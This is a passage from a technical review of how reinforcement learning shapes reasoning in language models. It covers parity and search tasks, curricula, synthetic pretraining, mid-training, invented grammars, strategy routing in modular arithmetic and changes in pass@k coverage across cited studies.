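P(chosen | correct) × (1 − P(chosen)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

which simplifies to P(chosen | correct) − P(chosen). In other words, training reinforces a step if it is more common in correct attempts than in attempts overall. If the model chooses the step half the time in the first example, 75 per cent of its correct attempts contain the step, and the difference is +0.25. In the second example, 50 per cent of correct attempts contain it, and the difference is zero.

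Barzilai and colleagues then prove a positive result for cases where the right step at every position has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α above zero, and every wrong step has a ratio below 1. If this remains true as training makes the right steps more likely, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. Learning is slower if α is small or if the base model rarely chooses the right steps.

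For example, the condition holds when each mistake halves the chance of a correct answer. The right step then has a ratio of at least 2 at every position, no matter how long the chain is.

In parity problems, a single correct choice barely raises the model's chance of success. The model reads a string of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to output the product of a hidden subset of them. At each position it chooses whether to include the number. If it gets even one choice wrong, its answer is right half the time, no better than guessing, so a correct choice helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a string of d numbers and a base model that chooses at random, the success rate after a correct choice is 1 + 1/2ᵈ⁻¹ times the rate after a wrong one. With 20 numbers, a correct choice raises the success rate from 50 per cent to about 50.0001 per cent. The number of updates needed to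 learn the task grows exponentially with the length of the string.

A weak base model can cause training to settle on the wrong method. In Barzilai and colleagues' example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1, but accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt is 1. Suppose the model writes a 1 at each position with probability p. If the first digit is 1, the answer is correct with probability p. If it is 2, the answer is correct with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore more likely to give a correct answer only if p is above one third. A base model that starts above one third learns to write 1, 1 and always succeeds, while one that starts below it learns to write 2, 2 and succeeds half the time.

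The exact threshold depends on the algorithm. Barzilai and colleagues train only on correct attempts, whereas GRPO gives more weight to rare successes on the harder prompt. The same calculation for GRPO with large groups gives a threshold of one quarter.

The theoretical model leaves out much of what happens in a real language model. In it, the operations never change, no two give the same output, the chain has a fixed length, and learning which operation to use at one position doesn't affect any other position. The theory therefore covers choosing among existing operations, not learning new ones.

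The theorem counts updates rather than attempts, a limitation that matters more for Manufactoria. Barzilai and colleagues assume that the model keeps trying until it has enough correct answers for each update. Suppose that an answer is correct only if all 30 steps are right, and that the base model gets each one right half the time. A wrong step then always leads to failure, so the ratio for the right step is infinite and the theorem implies that learning takes few updates. But the model would need about a billion attempts to find its first correct answer. Sun and colleagues faced this difficulty with the pass-or-fail reward. A model can learn from such a reward only if correct steps make success more likely and success happens often enough to observe.

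### Easier problems as stepping stones

Training on easier problems can also produce the first successes. Sun and colleagues tried this on HAS as an alternative to partial credit, training the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model learned to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles after training on REGEX, where the task is to check whether a whole tape matches a repeating pattern. It made little progress after training on COMPR, where the task is to read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, so what the model learns from the easier problems seems to matter more than their difficulty.

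Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a similar result on a search task. The model is given a star-shaped graph, with several branches extending from a centre, and must find the path from the centre to a given end point. With ten branches of ten nodes each, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods meant to give credit for individual steps or encourage varied attempts. Two of these methods estimate a step's value from how often attempts that continue from it succeed, so they usually have no useful information if every attempt fails.

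Prakash and Buvanesh then made half the training problems easier, with five branches of five nodes each, and kept the same algorithm and pass-or-fail reward. The model learned to solve the hard graphs. Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of five nodes each, the model learned to try only two branches before answering, and with five branches of two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

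Two studies seem to disagree about the value of such curricula. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), curriculum training raised coverage (pass@256) by an average of 9.8 percentage points over five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from training on easy problems before hard ones.

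Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on competition mathematics. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems that the model rarely or never solved, then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of them. Each round ended with GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty. The teacher's solutions add information that the model didn't produce itself, so the gain can't be credited to the order of the problems. The order also wasn't always from easy to hard. One model trained on only the hardest problems in the first round and on all difficulties in the last.

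Some of their numbers also warrant caution. They report that 226 of 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve became solvable, but for one model they count 86 unsolved problems while its benchmark scores imply 53. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. A model distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 15.2 per cent on MATH500 with one attempt. Formatting errors or cut-off answers could explain this, and part of the improvement may then come from fixing them. A useful control would be to give a model the same teacher solutions and then train it on randomly ordered problems.

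Mordig and colleagues tested the effect of the order of training problems alone, giving each schedule the same number of updates. They trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic word problems and logic puzzles. In one set of word problems, each inference builds on the previous one. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on problems with one to five inferences and tested it on problems with 11 or more. Its score rose from 3 per cent before training to 28 per cent after easy-to-hard training and 27 per cent after random mixing.

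Both schedules contained the same easy problems, which the models could usually solve from the start, so even random mixing gave them problems to build on. On another set of word problems, the same Llama model solved 4 per cent of those at the hardest training level before training and 94 per cent afterwards with either schedule. This fits the result of Prakash and Buvanesh, who mixed easy and hard graphs from the beginning. Having suitable easier problems in the training set appears to matter more than showing them first, although Mordig and colleagues note that the order might still affect how quickly a model learns.

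## Models whose pretraining data are fully known

To show that reinforcement learning taught a model a new skill, researchers must establish that the model lacked the skill beforehand. Outsiders cannot check this for most models, because companies that release a model's parameters seldom release the text it was trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of models with fully public data, warns that undisclosed training data can mislead researchers. If the training data included the benchmark questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can work as well as rewards for correct answers.

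Invented function names and puzzle languages solve only part of the problem, because the model may have learned the underlying method from ordinary code. Training a model from scratch on known data is a firmer solution. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of mathematical text and question-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others, which looks like sharpening. Later experiments also control the difficulty of the pretraining problems.

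### Word problems with a counted number of operations

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a very small model (100 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems. To make each problem, a program generates a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The researchers can change a problem's depth (the number of arithmetic operations) without changing its surface context (the story), and vice versa.

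A second program checks the steps in each solution. If a solution adds up the schools in a city that has 3 elementary, 3 high and 2 medical schools, that step must use those three quantities and arrive at 8. An attempt counts as correct only if every required step passes and the final answer is right, so right answers reached through wrong steps can't inflate pass@k.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they trained on. Training on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 within that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. The reward soon stopped rising during training on 7–10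 operations, because the problems were too easy, and during training on 17–20, because they were too hard.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They argue that this reconciles Yue and colleagues' results with those from synthetic tasks. The evidence that it adds no ability on easy problems is weaker than it looks, because the base model's pass@128 on them was already close to 100 per cent and could hardly rise. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is better evidence for their conclusion, although much of it could come from the model performing each step more reliably.

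The effect also depends on the share of hard problems in the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues saw the largest gain from reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations when the hardest pretraining problems made up 20 per cent of the data. Pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations then rose by more than 22 points. A larger share of the hardest pretraining problems produced a better final model but a smaller gain from reinforcement learning.

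### How much exposure a new context needs

In another experiment, the model was pretrained on problems of every length in one context but only on two-operation problems in a second. The second-context problems made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally, with problems of 2 to 20 operations. At 0 and 0.1 per cent, the model failed to transfer its skill to the second context. At 1 and 10 per cent it succeeded, with gains of up to 60 points in pass@128.

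The threshold for this model therefore lies between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens. The threshold also depends on what the exposure contains. In a related experiment, the second context again made up 0.1 per cent of the data but included problems of every length, and the skill carried over substantially even when reinforcement learning used only the first context. Complete examples seem to help more than the same share of fragments.

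The failure at zero exposure may occur because a model that was never trained on a sentence about schools has had no practice with the words and must learn them from a reward it never receives. Large language models have been trained on text about schools, zoos and most other everyday subjects, so the 1 per cent figure can't serve as a rule for them. It might be a better guide for specialised notation or a new programming language.

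### Mid-training

Mid-training comes between pretraining and the final stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model usually still learns by predicting the next token, but from a smaller, more specialised collection of text, often rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition, and some developers use it for training on longer documents.

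Zhang and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. They converted the cost of reinforcement learning into mid-training tokens:

equivalent tokens = 5/3 × problems × rollouts per problem × tokens per rollout

In reinforcement learning, one problem with 6 rollouts of 2,048 tokens uses as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training. On the hardest problems, which had 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent, and giving 80 per cent of the compute to reinforcement learning worked best. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, giving it 20 per cent produced the best pass@1.

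The advantage of mid-training shrank with larger budgets. From 8.4 billion tokens upwards, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, though the mix with 80 per cent reinforcement learning kept the best pass@1. This suggests mid-training mostly gets the model to the same coverage sooner. The two stages differ in more than compute, because mid-training also shows the model correct worked solutions.

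### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Zhang and colleagues also tried including the step checker in the reward:

reward = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × share of steps that are right

They got the best balance with α = 0.2, and pass@1 on the hardest problems rose by 4 to 5 per cent. At that setting, a wrong answer with nine of ten steps right receives a reward of 0.72, more than the 0.68 for a right answer with six of ten. A stricter version, which rewarded a right answer only if every step was right, also helped. Some of the gain is unsurprising, because the test used the same step checker that the model had just trained on. Few real tasks have a program that can check every step.

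### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an even simpler world, in which they could classify every step the model wrote. It has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one to three fixed strings. Contraction is the reverse, replacing a string with its letter. Three of the rules are a → qs, q → nd and s → iq, so the word "ndiq" contracts to "a" in three steps:

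1. Replace "nd" with "q", giving "qiq".
2. Replace "iq" with "s", giving "qs".
3. Replace "qs" with "a".

They pretrained a small 12-layer transformer on random chains of such single steps, then used GRPO to train it to contract long words to one letter. The reward required only the proper format and the right final letter. The model had 256 tokens for each solution. That was enough to write out every step only at the first of five difficulty levels, so the model had to combine steps to solve the harder problems. For example, replacing "qiq" with "a" merges the last two steps above, and replacing "ndiq" with "qs" merges the first two. Neither kind of shortcut appeared in the pretraining data.

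With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5 per cent of the problems at level one, 18.75 per cent at level two, 6.25 per cent at level three and none at levels four or five. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at levels four and five within 16 attempts, although its training problems went no higher than level three. Valid shortcuts that merge successive steps became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end of training, most of the shortcuts were repeats of ones the model had found earlier.

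This is unusually clear evidence that the model learned a procedure that its pretraining data did not contain. But the problems are difficult because of the length limit, and with more room the base model might have solved some of them one step at a time. The model learned a shorter way to reach answers, which isn't quite the same as learning to reach answers that the base model couldn't reach at any length.

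### Why rejection fine-tuning kept the invalid shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), using the same problems, group size and optimiser for both and sampling fresh solutions for RFT throughout training. RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving.

RFT explored plenty of shortcuts but failed because most were invalid, such as replacing "diq" with "a", which no combination of the rules allows. Invalid shortcuts could still earn the reward, since with 20 letters, a model that jumped to a random one would hit the target within 16 attempts 56 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning had the same loophole, but its invalid shortcuts stayed rare.

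To explain the difference, Abdulsalam and colleagues calculate how GRPO treats any feature of a solution. Suppose that n of G rollouts succeed, and that the feature appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. The direction of the update depends on

k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)

Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's share among successes minus its share among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes it less likely. RFT trains only on the successes, so it teaches the model to copy the shortcut. This supports the earlier suggestion that RFT did poorly on string functions because it can't learn from failures.

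However, RFT also spends more of its training than GRPO on problems the model has already mastered, which could matter on hard problems. If the model solves a problem in all four attempts, RFT gets four examples to copy, while GRPO gets no signal.

### Basic operations have to appear in sequences

Abdulsalam and colleagues then varied the pretraining data by making contractions more or less likely at each step. The model learned more valid shortcuts, and learned them sooner, when contractions were common, but it never learned them reliably when contractions were rare.

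When contractions are more frequent, they also tend to follow one another more often, so either their number or their arrangement could explain this. A control matched the overall share of contractions in one of the successful runs but had fewer of them in a row. The resulting model behaved much like those that had seen few contractions. Pretraining had to include the basic operations in sequences that reinforcement learning could compress, because practice with the operations alone was not enough.

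*Primitives and Paths* reports a related result for three existing models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning taught them two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds 3 to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning left both Qwen models at zero. The Gemma model reached 48 per cent because, according to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning. After training on only 100 worked examples of mixed problems, the larger Qwen model scored 6 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 per cent.

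### From small models to large ones

The grammar result partly carries over to a larger model. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model only on single-step simplifications. The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits that needed a shortcut, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts and with every step valid.

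It also applied a closely related shortcut that training had never required, getting 7 of 9 cases right. It got 0 of 11 right on a shortcut with a different structure, simplifying "(X and Y) or X" to X. The original problem returns with this larger model, though, because Qwen3-4B's pretraining data almost certainly included text about logic, and the model may recognise familiar operations despite their new names.

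Chess games provide known data on a larger scale. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of candidate moves and ran GRPO on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the top three, but it also strengthened more wrong moves. Pass@16 barely changed for the larger models. A model already samples a move with 4 per cent probability about once in 25 attempts, so raising such a move into the top three can also count as sharpening.

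The order of training stages also matters when models are pretrained on ordinary text. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on a known mixture of 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning at various points during pretraining. On school word problems, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model, but after supervised fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning causes this sharpening, but 32 attempts is too few to settle the question, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more to catch up with the reinforcement-trained versions.

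Bansal and colleagues also found that, on competition-style problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning far more than making the model four times larger. This agrees with the small-model finding that the right preparation matters.

The largest test of that idea is *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which used seven models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the average score on six mathematics, programming and science benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Reinforcement learning without mid-training was much less effective on most of the models. Adding science to the mid-training data allowed gains of 17 to 28 points on a science benchmark during reinforcement learning, while changing the reinforcement learning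 problems shifted results by less than 2 points.

The broad lesson about preparation therefore seems to hold well beyond 100 million parameters, but the particular thresholds may not. Because mid-training in *PRISM* included worked reasoning, part of its benefit may resemble distillation. Runwal and colleagues also started from existing models whose earlier training they did not control, so their results can't show where any particular skill came from.

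## Choosing among known strategies

Preparation can give a model more than one way to solve a problem. Two studies from 2026 attribute much of the effect of reinforcement learning to better choices among methods the model already has. *Select and Improve*, by Akshay Krishnamurthy, Audrey Huang and Nived Rajaraman, used a small model and synthetic arithmetic problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, followed larger models trained on ordinary mathematics.

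### Two ways to solve a disguised sum

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 11, in which the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, so 7 + 5 = 1. Each problem replaces the numbers with symbols, such as e2 for 3, and begins with a new list of replacements. The symbols are meant to keep the model from relying on mathematics it learned in pretraining, although every solution starts by translating them back into numbers.

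In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the steps and the result and has to find the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the steps in the order given, while backward reasoning begins with the last step and undoes them one by one. Either method can solve either kind of problem, as these two examples show in ordinary numbers:

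| Problem | Forward reasoning | Backward reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: start with 7, add 3, add 10, multiply by 4 | 7 → 10 → 9 → 3 | Call the result x. Undoing the steps gives 3x − 13 = 7, so x = 3 |
| Inversion: a number plus 3, plus 1, makes 3 | Call the number x. Then x + 4 = 3, so x = 10 | 3 → 2 → 10 |

Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4 modulo 11, because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. Forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion, because the model only has to track one number, whereas with the other method it has to build and solve an equation.

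### Learning which method fits

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. One copy was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward solutions, and a third on a random mixture of both.

All three models scored about 80 per cent on new problems of the same length, but for different reasons. The forward-only model solved nearly all evaluation problems but only 60 to 65 per cent of inversion problems. The backward-only model solved nearly all inversion problems but only 55 to 60 per cent of evaluation problems. The mixed model could use both methods but chose between them at random, so it used the less suitable one about half the time.

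They then trained each copy with GRPO on 1,024 problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer. The mixed model reached at least 95 per cent in all three runs, while the forward-only model levelled off near 60 per cent and the backward-only model near 50. The scores on these longer problems show where the difference came from:

| Methods taught | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after |
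|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Within about 40 training steps, the mixed model had learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, or routing. In *Echo Chamber*, by contrast, reinforcement learning amplified one pattern from pretraining and suppressed the rest. The mixed model kept both methods because each earned rewards on its own kind of problem. When 90 per cent of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90 per cent of the model's solutions used forward reasoning. The researchers suggest that routing could also explain why habits such as backtracking became more common in DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test this.

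The single-method models barely improved on the problems that didn't suit their method. On long problems of that kind, they did little better than random guessing, which is right one time in 11, or 9 per cent. At least one of eight random guesses is right 53 per cent of the time, so many groups would have contained both successes and failures. But rewarding a lucky guess doesn't favour one way of working over another.

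Routing also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times as high, the mixed model's reward ended between 51 and 54 per cent in three of four configurations. A model with only one method would get about the same reward, so in these runs the mixed model may have settled on a single method before learning when to use each.

### Getting better at a method

Reinforcement learning also made the model better at carrying out a method, an effect Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy improvement. The clearest case is the backward-only model, which had no other method to choose but still improved from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on long inversion problems.

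They regard selection as the main source of the mixed model's gain. The scores of the single-method models allow a rough check. Suppose that a model with both methods carries out each one as well as the corresponding single-method model. If the two kinds of problem count equally, its expected accuracy on long problems is:

| | Method chosen at random | Better method always chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Skill before reinforcement learning | 40% | 68% |
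| Skill after reinforcement learning | 54% | 98% |

Choosing strategies better would add 28 points on its own and executing them better would add 14, while both together add 58. Strategy choice seems to have the larger effect, but alone it would have left the model 30 points below its final score.

Improvement required harder problems in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. With problems of two to five steps instead, the backward-only model's score on long inversion problems fell from 38.9 to 25.6 per cent. The mixed model still learned to route, and its score rose from 64.3 to 91.5 per cent on long evaluation problems, but by only 5 points on long inversion problems.

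Much of this is probably because many groups gave no training signal. The backward-only model already solved nearly all the short inversion problems, so most groups for those problems would have contained only successes, leaving nothing to learn from. Most of the remaining signal would have come from evaluation problems, where the model's method worked badly.

The main results also held for arithmetic modulo 13. In another test, the mixed model nearly mastered training problems with up to 15 steps.

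### Passing one answer to the next problem

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also joined problems into chains. In one two-part chain, the first part is to find the number that makes 5 when multiplied by 5, which is 1. The second part is to find the number that makes 1 when the first answer is added to it, so the final answer is 0.

One model was fine-tuned on data that included two-part chains, and another on single problems only. Both then underwent reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The model that had seen two-part chains improved substantially on the longer ones. The other did not improve at all, although it could solve the individual parts.

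This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to nest string functions after fine-tuning on single functions. The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Modular arithmetic | String functions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning examples | 2,048, in a fixed format | About 116,000, written by the model itself |
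| Reinforcement learning problems | 1,024, with three to five parts | 50,000, with two functions |
| Rollouts per problem | 8 | 16 |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | Yes | No |

The most likely explanation is the size of the jump in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with nested pairs, which their model could already solve occasionally. The arithmetic model went straight from single problems to chains of at least three. Its rewards were also noisier, because a guessed arithmetic answer is right one time in 11, while a guessed string in Yuan and colleagues' task is almost never right. Lucky guesses could easily have outnumbered real solutions to the chains.

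Pretraining may also matter. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already have learned to compose functions, so reinforcement learning on strings could have amplified an existing tendency. The smaller Qwen model was also pretrained on undisclosed text, but its tendency to compose functions may have been weaker, or may have been lost during 20 passes over the same fine-tuning examples. Running reinforcement learning on two-part arithmetic chains, with no chains in the fine-tuning data, would help separate these explanations.

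### Mathematics training that helps some tasks and harms others

Real models can use far more than two methods, and nobody has a complete list. Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of selection in the pretrained-only Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained both with GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems.

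Mathematics scores generally rose, but the effects on other subjects varied:

| Benchmark | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
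| ToolUse (calls to software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on the same problems improved Qwen's planning and worsened its tool use, but had the opposite effects on Gemma. A gain in mathematics was therefore a poor guide to how other skills would change.

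Some of these changes probably reflect the form of an answer more than the reasoning behind it. On a tool-use prompt requesting facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model made a single correct call. After training, it made the same call, then generated made-up conversation and repeated the call, which the grader marked as wrong. Qwen's jump on CoQA may also partly reflect form, because a model that has only been pretrained often doesn't stop after a short answer.

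Other losses are harder to explain this way. In one question, the model has to check the claim that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, which the accompanying text dates to the 1840s. The original model correctly rejected the claim. The trained model answered in the required format but accepted the claim.

### Coverage on mathematics and on box-moving puzzles

Cheng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 attempts per problem to measure coverage. After mathematics training, pass@1 rose on all three mathematics benchmarks for both models, but pass@1024 fell in five of the six comparisons. This matches the pattern Yue and colleagues reported in 2025.

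The pattern was the opposite on BoxNet, a set of puzzles in which the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. The base models rarely solved these puzzles.

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after | Pass@1024, before | Pass@1024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
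| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The changes on AIME are too small to interpret. Each year has 30 questions, so every 6.7-point change in the table is a difference of two questions. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two counting questions. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model solved one three times and the other once, while the trained model solved neither. A true success rate of up to 0.29 per cent is compatible with 1,024 failures, so the trained model may still be able to solve both. On MATH500, the drop is 6 of 500 questions.

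BoxNet provides better evidence of a real change, because Qwen solved 17 more of the 100 puzzles after training. Gemma's coverage on BoxNet also rose, but its accuracy fell. The trained Gemma model gave 2,819 fewer correct answers than the original on the 16 puzzles that both versions solved, and 1,011 correct answers on 14 puzzles that only the trained version solved. One of those 14 required the model to deliver three boxes, first moving the blue one to a neighbouring square. The original model failed this puzzle in all 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved it 749 times.

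One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Checking every pair in the longest lists takes about 5 billion comparisons, but a program that sorts the list first can compute the sum much faster. The original Qwen model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. The version trained on mathematics and programming never solved it, and every program it wrote ran out of time.

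Cheng and colleagues suggest that training shifted the model's preferences away from the efficient method. The reward may have contributed, because programs received credit for the share of tests they passed, and a slow program can pass the tests with short inputs. Li and colleagues found in their coding experiments that partial credit can favour such programs over faster ones with a small bug.

### Fewer methods, and some that looked new

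To see whether the model's methods had changed, Cheng and colleagues took 240 mathematics, science and programming questions and sampled 16 solutions to each from the original Qwen model and 16 from the one trained on mathematics. One language model described the method in each solution and grouped matching methods. The solutions it received had no labels showing which model had written them. Another language model checked the results.

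After training, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. Of the original model's 16 solutions, eight kept the numbers in a sorted list and used binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain it. Six compared pairs directly, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's solutions used binary search.

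However, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a method that did not appear among the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. One such task was to find where one pattern occurs close to another in a text. The original model compared positions directly every time, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 solutions.

The original model may have known the method even though it didn't appear in its 16 solutions. A method used in 5 per cent of attempts has a 44 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 16, and one used in 17 per cent still has a 5 per cent chance. The original model already knew binary search, since it had used it on the other question, so training could have taught it only to choose binary search more often. A second set of 16 solutions from the original model would be a useful control, because it would also contain some methods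 missing from the first set.

### How a preference spreads to other problems

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which the language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then uses it to produce an answer. Training that makes a strategy more likely on one problem also makes it more likely on problems that the language model represents similarly, and this effect grows with the similarity.

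Let x′ be a new problem, z a strategy, and x₁, x₂ and so on the training problems. Write π₀ for the model's probabilities before training, π for those after it, and cᵢ for the similarity between the new problem and training problem i. Then

π(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × Πᵢ [π(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1, and Πᵢ means the product over all training problems.

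Suppose a model trains on one problem, which has a similarity of 0.5 to a new problem, and can solve either by algebra or exhaustive search. Training raises the probability of algebra on the training problem from 20 to 80 per cent, a factor of 4, and lowers that of search from 80 to 20 per cent, a factor of ¼. Because the similarity is 0.5, the factors for the new problem are the square roots of these, 2 and ½. If the model originally chose algebra 30 per cent of the time on the new problem, applying the factors gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for algebra and 0.7 × ½ = 0.35 for search. Dividing by their sum, 0.95, gives algebra a new probability of 63 per cent. This change helps if algebra is the better strategy for the new problem and harms if search is.

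The same mechanism can change coverage without adding or removing a strategy. Suppose a model picks the only working strategy for a problem once in 10,000 attempts and always carries it out correctly. Its chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts is about 10 per cent. If training on similar problems makes the strategy 100 times more likely, that chance rises to nearly 100 per cent, although pass@1 rises by only about 1 percentage point. The reverse change would make the model seem to have lost the ability to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage at N attempts depends mainly on problems with success rates near 1/N, so a benchmark's average pass@1 is a poor guide to coverage at 1,024 attempts.

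### What supervised fine-tuning does to the list

The theory also gives a reason why supervised fine-tuning might cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that solves a training problem, and under the theory's assumptions the strategies that survive keep their original proportions to one another. Fine-tuning reinforces only the strategy in the example solution. If three strategies solve a problem and the examples always use the same one, the model learns to neglect the other two, which it may need for other problems.

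The measured results partly fit. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the Qwen model. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, while Qwen's fell on ten and rose on four. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the teacher's methods were closer to those Qwen already tended to use. Fine-tuning also improved Qwen's mathematics more than reinforcement learning did, raising its AIME 2024 score to 63.0 per cent, compared with 33.1 per cent after reinforcement learning.

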